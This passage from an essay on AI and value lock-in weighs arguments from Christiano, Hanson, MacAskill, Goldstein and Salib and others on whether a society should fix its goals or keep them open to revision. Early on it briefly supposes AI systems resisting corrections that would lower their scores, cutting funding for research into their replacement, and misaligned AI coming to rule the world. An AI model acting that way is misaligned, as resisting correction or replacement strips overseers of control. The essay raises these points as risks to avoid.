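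- **Competition:** a company or police force that gave up its AI would fall behind those that didn't.
- **Lobbying:** people who profited from the systems would resist regulation.
- **Ambiguity:** the official statistics would look excellent, so critics would have little more than a feeling that something was wrong.
- **Dependence:** society would need AI as it now needs electricity, and would have closed the schools that trained people to do the work.
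- **Resistance:** the systems might oppose any correction that would lower their scores.

Clarke thinks competition, lobbying and ambiguity would delay a correction, while dependence on the systems and their resistance to correction could make the situation permanent. Dependence and lobbying also entrench ordinary targets, but ordinary targets can't defend themselves. How well these systems could defend themselves depends on how general they are. One that only tries to minimise today's complaints to the police might offer better protection to people who stay silent. One that can make long-term plans might cut funding for research into its replacement.

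Clarke's historical parallel is the British colonisation of New Zealand. Māori tribes sold land for guns and metal tools. Each tribe had reason to trade because neighbours with guns could destroy a tribe without them. Trade also made the Māori richer at first. In 1848 the British bought over 30 per cent of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. When British and Māori aims later diverged, the British broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. By 1872 the Māori had lost much of their influence over the country's future.

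The case shows how a series of reasonable bargains can end in a loss of control. But the British had their own aims from the start, and measurement had little to do with the loss of control. Clarke calls such precedents "far from decisive" and recommends looking for cases where the same mechanisms did not lead to lock-in.

In the comments on Christiano's post, Shulman argued that a society only partly in control of its AI would not stay that way for long. If its systems were fairly well aligned, people would use them to build better ones and undo the damage. If people had already lost the power to reverse course, they would soon lose control almost completely. Christiano (2019) accepted that the period of gradual decline might be brief, and thought people would most likely solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. On Shulman's view, permanent rule by crude metrics is unlikely, but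 the decline could still leave people unable to choose anything better.

### When everyone trusts the same adviser

People might also converge on a false belief because they and their AI systems keep repeating it to each other. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this mathematically. In the model, each person in a group repeatedly measures some quantity, with slight errors. An AI adviser learns what they all believe, combines their beliefs and tells them the result. Each person then treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier opinion. The AI learns their new opinions, and everyone counts the same evidence again.

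The outcome depends on how much the two sides trust each other. If the AI gives each person's stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight of λ₂, then in a group of N, counting the AI, the belief never settles on the truth when

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, one AI and weights of 0.2 on each side, confidence grows fourfold (100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4) each time it passes from the people to the AI and back. After ten rounds, the group gives its earliest evidence about a million times its proper weight, so an early error outweighs anything people learn later. With weights of 0.05, the product is 0.25, so the feedback shrinks each round and the group finds the truth.

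The threshold looks easy to cross in a large population, but people may trust an adviser less if they know it is summarising millions of strangers. The model also assumes that nobody realises the evidence is circular. It describes beliefs about facts, while much of the disagreement about a society's goal concerns values. It applies more directly to a question such as whether raising national income has made people healthier, and a shared error about that could keep a bad target in place.

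Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model acting as people and another acting as their adviser. They gave the copies opinions on four topics from an internet debating forum, and on every topic the group ended up near one extreme. This shows that language models can behave this way with each other, but people have experiences and friends that might pull them back from an extreme.

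Evidence about real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations with two families of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, on a site with about 167,000 users. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, mainly on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. It also turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version, as one would expect if the new version had absorbed users' opinions and repeated them. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures suggested less variety after an update, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

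Something else may have changed on those dates, and Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They suggest experiments that randomly vary what a chatbot tells people, which would be a much better test. A narrower range of ideas in messages to a chatbot also doesn't show that people in a society have become unable to change their views.

### Rivals, decay and doubtful steps

Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would make values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson, 2022), he points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person and still change their values greatly. Software doesn't age, but he says it "consistently rots". He also notes that immortal beings could keep competing with each other, so immortality doesn't explain how one of them would take over the world.

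The checks against drift are a partial answer. An institution run by AGI could restore its founders from a backup or test its officials in a thousand simulated crises, which a nation can't do. Software often degrades because the machines and programs around it change, and a dominant institution could prevent those changes by stopping technological progress. The answer is much weaker for an institution that wants to keep growing, because it would have to keep rebuilding itself without ever changing its goal. Hanson also expects Earth's civilisation to meet alien competitors in about a billion years. That would rule out permanent lock-in, but not lock-in for the millions of years that *AGI and Lock-in* mainly discusses.

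The takeover is harder to explain. MacAskill thinks AI might improve itself so quickly that a country with a small lead would soon be far ahead of everyone else. Hanson has long been sceptical of such scenarios. In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib make the related objection that the argument for lock-in assumes a dominant institution already exists, although none ever has. They see no obvious path to one if AGI emerges in liberal democracies, which divide power partly to prevent such dominance.

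Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rival groups might agree to create a dominant institution. Each group would get some of what it wanted, and could trust AI systems designed to enforce the bargain to prevent later cheating. Goldstein and Salib reply that contracts, elections and laws already let people make commitments of many lengths and strengths, and ask why anyone would prefer one that could never end. A country might accept a permanent treaty if it expected to lose a war without one, or countries might agree to a temporary treaty and repeatedly extend it. Still, the objection identifies a real gap, because even though there is a fairly strong argument that a dominant institution could preserve its goal, the claim that one will exist is largely speculation.

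Even a dominant institution would have to entrust its essential work to AI systems that shared its goal, and nobody has yet solved the alignment problem. Goldstein and Salib think AI agents may have goals of their own, in which case leaders would have to bargain with them much as rulers have bargained with armies and taxpayers. A regime that couldn't count on its own police might be no more stable than past regimes. Finnveden and colleagues answer that if people keep building more capable AI without learning to align it, misaligned AI systems will likely end up ruling the world, rather than human politics continuing as before. They assume that governments and companies would deploy AGI they couldn't control. If they held back, nobody would yet have the means to fix a goal permanently, and the next generation could still replace it.

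## Whether to fix a goal or keep it open to revision

Even a society that could make its goal permanent would have to decide whether it should. The argument for keeping the goal open to revision has three premises:

1. Any goal that a society chooses now is probably mistaken.
2. Mistakes about the goal are costly.
3. Revision tends to correct them.

The argument depends heavily on the third premise. Suppose a society has an 80 per cent chance of having chosen a bad goal, and later replaces it with another picked in the same way (the figures are invented). It has a 16 per cent chance of swapping a bad goal for a good one (0.8 × 0.2) and the same chance of swapping a good goal for a bad one (0.2 × 0.8). On average it gains nothing, and it has the burden of making the change. The fact that the first goal is probably wrong is therefore a reason to keep it open to revision only if later choices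 are likely to be better.

### Why the first choice is probably wrong

Persson and Savulescu point out in *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024) that slavery would still exist if the dominant values of the eighteenth century had become permanent. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse add that people who lived with slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishments often didn't see that these were wrong, and sometimes even the victims didn't.

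People today disagree too much about morality for most of them to be right. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how the present looks from several moral views. Opponents of abortion see more than 70 million wrongful deaths a year. Cosmopolitans see millions of children dying of diseases that are easy to prevent, and many religious believers see most of humanity following the wrong faith. A society that made any one of these views permanent would be making a grave mistake according to most of the others.

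Detailed goals are more likely to need revision than modest ones. "Nobody may own another person" is unlikely to need any. A formula for national welfare has to specify how much weight sleep gets relative to schooling and at what point a life is worth living, and the first attempt is unlikely to get all of that right.

### Value as a product of factors

MacAskill and Moorhouse defend the second premise by arguing that a single flaw could remove most of the future's value. They assign a value of 0 to human extinction and 1 to the best feasible future, which humanity would reach only if things went exceptionally well. A future has a value of 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

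They then describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free to live almost as they like, without war or environmental destruction. Even this future might fall far short of the best. Its people might treat digital minds as property, for example, or have the wrong idea of wellbeing and fill the world with "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but have no friendships or independence. Such a world could be close to ideal if only experience matters, but it might be nearly worthless if friendship and independence matter too.

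One way to model this is to multiply the factors that make a future good:

V = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ

Each factor, such as freedom or variety, is scored from 0 to 1, and the scores are multiplied together. A society that scores 90 per cent on all ten factors therefore achieves only about 35 per cent of the possible value, because 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. A society that scores 100 per cent on nine factors and zero on the tenth achieves none. An index that averaged the ten factors would give both societies the same high score of 90 per cent.

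MacAskill and Moorhouse also treat the factors as random. If there are five, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected value of the future is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of about 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile has a value of about 0.48, so most futures in this model achieve less than a tenth of the value of the best ones.

The model is illustrative, and much of its result comes from its assumptions. It treats the factors as independent, but a society that thinks carefully about one moral question may think carefully about others. If a single random draw set all five factors, the expected value would be one sixth, more than five times as high. This suggests that a society could gain more from improving how it makes decisions in general than from perfecting any one factor, which lends some support to investing in revision.

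### The view that many futures are nearly as good as the best

Many people would say that the common-sense utopia, a peaceful world of a hundred billion happy people, is already close to the best possible future. They may think there is a limit to how good things can get. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi admit that, by their own common-sense intuitions, no future is good enough to justify giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1 per cent chance of that future and a 99.9 per cent risk of extinction.

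MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that such a limit makes good futures easy to reach only if it takes a particular form. Suppose a theory adds up good and bad things separately, with the same limit on each, and counts one common-sense utopia as more than halfway to the limit. If a civilisation spread across 10²² stars and made all but one of them wonderful, the misery around that one star would still remove more than half of the achievable value. A theory that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit avoids this result. But under such a theory, if millions of galaxies of happiness and misery exactly cancelled out, adding one happy solar system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

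These are real difficulties, but the alternatives are also hard to accept. If value has no limit and grows in proportion to resources, a flourishing civilisation across the whole Milky Way achieves only about one 20-billionth of the possible value, since roughly 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Some readers will reject the theory for this reason, but the second premise doesn't depend on it. China's limit on births and its grain targets did enormous harm within one country and one lifetime, which is reason enough for a society to fear a mistaken goal.

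Another reason for optimism is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. If he is right, early mistakes matter little in the long run. But this does not support fixing a goal, because a civilisation can approach a better path only if it is free to change direction.

### Does revision correct mistakes?

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse think the abolition of slavery and the spread of votes for women are weak evidence that societies will improve their values when they can, because people today got their values from the process they are judging. It is therefore unsurprising that they approve of where it led. If Germany had won the Second World War, its citizens might now describe the spread of authoritarian values as progress.

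Even if the progress was real, it may not continue, because revision probably works much better for mistakes that hurt people who can complain. Enslaved people, workers and women helped bring about change by protesting, going on strike and persuading others. Farmed animals can't do this, and factory farms, which did not exist in 1900, now kill more than 70 billion land animals a year. People who don't yet exist can't protest either, nor can digital minds whose designers made them content to serve.

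More thought might also drive people further apart. Two people who start in the same place will still be close together after each walks ten metres, but may be far apart after each walks a hundred miles. MacAskill and Moorhouse think moral reflection has barely begun, so today's agreement may be weak evidence that people will agree after further reflection. MacAskill estimates that the expected value of a future in which humanity survives is only 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be.

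A more immediate worry is that the people who revise a goal will revise it in their own favour. Goldstein and Salib use a theory of political survival that helps explain when this is likely. A ruler with a billion pounds who needs the support of 100 generals can give each of them £10 million. A leader with the same sum who needs 10 million voters could give each only £100, and will usually win more support by spending the money on schools and clean water. The same reasoning should apply to the choice of a measure. A ruler who depends on the generals will choose a welfare formula that suits them, while one who depends on half the electorate has to choose a formula that much of the public can accept. The third premise is therefore much more plausible where many people hold power, though even a large majority can neglect everyone outside it.

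### The worth of a promise

People sometimes have good reason to prevent themselves from changing course. The social theorist Jon Elster lists several in *Ulysses Revisited* (2009). They may fear acting in a passion, expect their preferences to change, or know they will be tempted to break a plan. So they remove an option, attach a penalty to it or delay it. Elster calls this precommitment, and the standard example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

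Governments face a version of this problem even when they are calm and well informed. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that a government that makes the best choice at every moment can do worse than one bound by a rule. They called this time inconsistency. One of their examples was a flood plain. To use invented figures, suppose families would gain £10 million by building houses there, a dam to protect the houses would cost the government £15 million, and floods would do £20 million of damage without the dam. The government announces that it won't build the dam. But once the houses are there, the dam is cheaper than the flood damage. The families foresee this and build their houses, the government builds the dam, and the country as a whole loses £5 million. If the government could make its refusal binding, the families would build somewhere else.

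A society that might change its goal next year will struggle to make promises like this, and it may need to make many. Verfassungsblog describes national climate laws as attempts to bind later governments, and cites a finding that 56 countries had passed such laws, covering 53 per cent of emissions in 2020. It argues that the laws' credibility depends on how much trying to evade them hurts a government politically.

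But a promise has to last only as long as the decisions that rely on it. A family choosing where to build cares about the next few decades, and a firm that builds a wind farm wants to know the rules for perhaps 25 years. Nobody makes an investment that requires a society to keep the same goal for a million years. Time inconsistency is therefore a good reason to revise goals slowly and predictably, but a poor reason never to revise them.

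The analogy between constitutions and Ulysses may also be limited. Elster once took self-binding to be the essence of making a constitution, but in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he says he changed his mind under the influence of the historian Jens Arup Seip, who told him that in politics people try "only to bind others". Elster thinks this goes too far but is closer to the truth than his earlier view. He notes that Ulysses also put wax in his rowers' ears, so he constrained others as well as himself. In an essay also titled *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust, the one who gave the order or the one who wants to be untied. The question is harder for a society, because the people who set a goal may have died long before those who want to change it were born.

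Minorities have the strongest reason to want permanent rights, because a right that next year's majority can repeal offers them little security. *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* examines how a government that rests on consent can make its founding agreement so hard to change. It begins with Rousseau's remark that it is absurd for the will to put itself in chains for the future. Part of the answer is that some rights keep revision possible. If a majority abolishes elections or bans criticism, later majorities can't undo its mistakes. A society that protects these rights from repeal gives up the power to abolish them so that it can still revise its other decisions.

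MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox", because people have to fix some institutions and ideas to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. Persson and Savulescu reply that a society committed to tolerance might allow intolerant groups to grow until they win. A society can reduce this danger by tolerating opinions but not attempts to end elections, though somebody then has to distinguish between the two.

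### Who would do the fixing

Some critics object to choosing permanent values for other people at all. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, observes that most of MacAskill's historical examples of lasting values came from conquest, and calls locking in values the project of "team evil", meaning imperialists, colonialists and religious monopolists. He thinks MacAskill and his allies are claiming to legislate for humanity when nobody has given them that authority.

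Schliesser's objection is partly unfair, since MacAskill writes about lock-in largely as a danger to avoid. But MacAskill and Assadi also recommend improving whatever does become permanent, partly by ensuring that "responsible, humble and morally-motivated actors" design it. The objection applies to that proposal, because most would-be founders think they fit the description. Schliesser also argues, more constructively, that MacAskill pays too little attention to the institutions that sustain many values at once.

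MacAskill and Assadi give an example in which the temptation to fix a society's government is strong. Terrorists have weapons that could kill everyone, and the chance that this happens within the century is 1 per cent. A world government would remove the risk. But it would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at all later times. If the future without it is worth 100, the expected values are

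no world government: 0.99 × 100 = 99

world government: 1 × 95 = 95

A society that cared only about avoiding catastrophe would choose the world government and be worse off. MacAskill and Assadi use this example to argue against Bostrom's principle that people acting for the general good should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

The answer depends on the numbers. The two options are equal when the risk is 5 per cent, and above that the world government is better. If the 1 per cent risk came back every century, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be only about 90 per cent, so over a long enough future the world government would be the better option. The example therefore shows that people should weigh the drawbacks of permanence against the size of the danger, not that they should always refuse to fix something in order to survive. The best choice would be a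 world government that removed the risk and then dissolved itself, if anyone could guarantee that it would dissolve.

### Laws that expire

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution and law to lapse after 19 years because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". MacAskill's main practical example is Intelsat, a multilateral project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones five years later, and brought them into force four years after that. Other countries were more willing to join an American project because its first terms were temporary. This one success is better evidence that temporary terms can attract members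 than that they lead to better permanent terms.

Expiry makes it less likely that a goal will be fixed too early, because its supporters have to win again. If renewal takes a majority, 45 per cent of a parliament can't keep an old goal in place, whereas they could easily block a repeal that took two thirds. But renewal votes can be exploited. A small party whose votes are necessary can threaten to let a useful measure lapse unless it gets a concession on something else, and a government can schedule the vote just after a good year. How well expiry works depends largely on what happens if nobody agrees. The law could keep the old measure for two years without its legal force, so that officials have figures to work with and no one gains much from the deadlock.

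A review date is milder than an expiry date, because the goal stays in force unless someone changes it. This gives troublemakers less power, but it also makes the review easier to treat as a formality. Suppose a country reviews its goal every 20 years, and each review has a 30 per cent chance of replacing a bad one. A bad goal then has an 83 per cent chance of being replaced within five reviews. If the reviewers have built their careers on the goal, and each review has only a 2 per cent chance of replacing it, the chance over five reviews falls to about 10 per cent. Choosing independent reviewers may matter more than choosing the right interval.

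Expiry dates and reviews cannot restrain a government that uses its first term to make later votes meaningless. They work only if courts, soldiers and officials would obey a parliament that refused to renew the goal.

### Limits, measures and rivals

A society could leave its goal open to revision and fix only the limits on how it may pursue that goal. Rights can serve as these limits, and rights to vote and speak also protect people who want to change the goal. The danger is that the society will fix the wrong rights. Eighteenth-century property rights covered slaves, and slaveholders defended owning them as a right. Interest groups also have a reason to get their privileges listed as rights, because the privileges are then harder to take away. A short list concerned mainly with bodily safety and political freedom is less exposed to both problems than a long one.

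Such a list may need additions as circumstances change. Goldstein and Salib argue that if AI systems could vote, whoever could afford the most computing power might buy an election by creating voters, since AI systems would be cheap to copy. They suggest limiting AI systems' total share of the vote, or the rate at which anyone can create them, through rules that an ordinary majority could not change. Without some entrenched rule like this, a society might lose its ability to correct mistakes even if it still held elections.

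If a government uses several measures and no single number defines success, people can cite one indicator as evidence against another without having to overturn an official definition. But ministers can also choose which indicators to talk about. If 31 indicators rose or fell at random, ministers would have about 15 successes to announce in an average year. A government could limit this by naming a few headline indicators before the results arrive and having someone else write the annual summary.

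Independent measurement is the best protection against false figures, as China's automatic pollution monitors showed, but it does little to keep a goal open to revision. It may even discourage revision, because a trusted number is harder to dispute. A statistics office would contribute more to revision if the law required it to report regularly on what the official measure leaves out, and let it decide what to investigate. The government would then be tempted to appoint a more agreeable director, so the office would need a secure budget and long terms for its directors.

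Competing countries offer the most protection against a worldwide mistake. If ten countries each had an independent 20 per cent chance of choosing a good goal, there would be an 89 per cent chance that at least one did, compared with 20 per cent for a single world government. The others could see how its people lived and copy it. But countries also copy each other's mistakes, as they did with GDP, so the real advantage is smaller. They might also compete on whatever makes a country rich or strong in war, and copy the winner whether or not its people lived well. Schliesser notes that China's most fertile period of competing philosophies, the Hundred Schools of Thought, is also known as the Warring States period. He thinks many values can coexist without constant war, but several armed rivals would still pose some of the danger that the world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example was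 meant to remove.

### A good position from which to choose

MacAskill wants humanity to aim for a position from which it can choose well later. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines viatopia as a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Even without knowing its final goal, a society can seek things that are useful for almost any goal, such as scientific knowledge, peace and a very low risk of catastrophe. It can also keep many options open and organise its debates so that better arguments tend to win.

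MacAskill contrasts this with designing an ideal society, which people have done badly since Plato, and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. MacAskill thinks piecemeal engineering gives too little guidance when many large problems arrive together. For instance, a government may have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to make wiser decisions.

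The "long reflection", which he and Toby Ord proposed earlier, is one form that viatopia might take. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend a long time, perhaps many centuries, discussing what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that free societies could wait that long. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years, so someone would have to hold back such changes for society to spend 200 years preparing for them. If the long reflection only means that people keep debating what is valuable while they get on with their lives, liberal societies have been doing it for centuries. A superintelligent AI might complete the reflection in an hour, but society would then have to decide whether to obey its conclusions. Goldstein and Salib would let it argue its case like anyone else,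 and they suspect it would often fail to persuade people.

They would instead rely on markets and elections. Voters can notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge without knowing which policy is best, and the losers accept this because they may win next time. Markets correct mistakes about what people want, since a firm that misjudges this loses money to one that judges better. Goldstein and Salib recall that Karl Marx expected industrial capitalism to end in crisis. Wages rose instead, and democracies built welfare states that nobody could have planned in detail beforehand.

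They also question the aim of viatopia, which MacAskill defines more precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half that of the best feasible future. Suppose a small, well-meaning group could seize power, with a 20 per cent chance of reaching 50 per cent of the possible value and otherwise achieving nothing, while liberal institutions would certainly reach 45 per cent. The coup has an expected value of 10 per cent, but only it could produce a viatopia. This is a fair warning against treating the threshold as a target, but not a strong objection to MacAskill, who wrote with Moorhouse that there is "nothing magical" about the 50 per cent line, and that moving from 10 to 20 per cent is worth as much as moving from 45 to 55.

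The two sides agree on more than you would expect from their labels. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* quotes MacAskill as saying that the main question is how to build a society whose moral views improve over time, and most of his proposals for this are liberal. Goldstein and Salib accept that liberalism might achieve only 10 per cent of what is physically possible, close to MacAskill's own estimate for the future, but say it would still be the right choice if nothing else did better.

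Goldstein and Salib disagree more with MacAskill and Moorhouse about mistakes that nobody complains about. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about futures whose inhabitants are content, perhaps because someone designed them to be, since elections can't correct a mistake that no voter minds. Goldstein and Salib answer that people who hide from unwelcome moral arguments lose influence to those who go out and debate, so open societies should tend to learn. Debate may correct errors that somebody is willing to argue about. Goldstein and Salib also judge markets by how well they satisfy people's preferences, and concede that lock-in would be more worrying if welfare consists of something else.

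They also disagree about decisions that no later generation could reverse. MacAskill would delay settling other star systems, because whoever claims them first might keep them permanently. Goldstein and Salib would assign property rights and let trade redistribute them, as markets eventually did with Rockefeller's oil empire and Carnegie's steel empire. But governments could break up Standard Oil because it operated within their reach, and they might have no such power over a distant star. The case for elections is that voters can undo mistakes they have seen, so even a committed liberal has reason to postpone the few decisions that voters could never undo.
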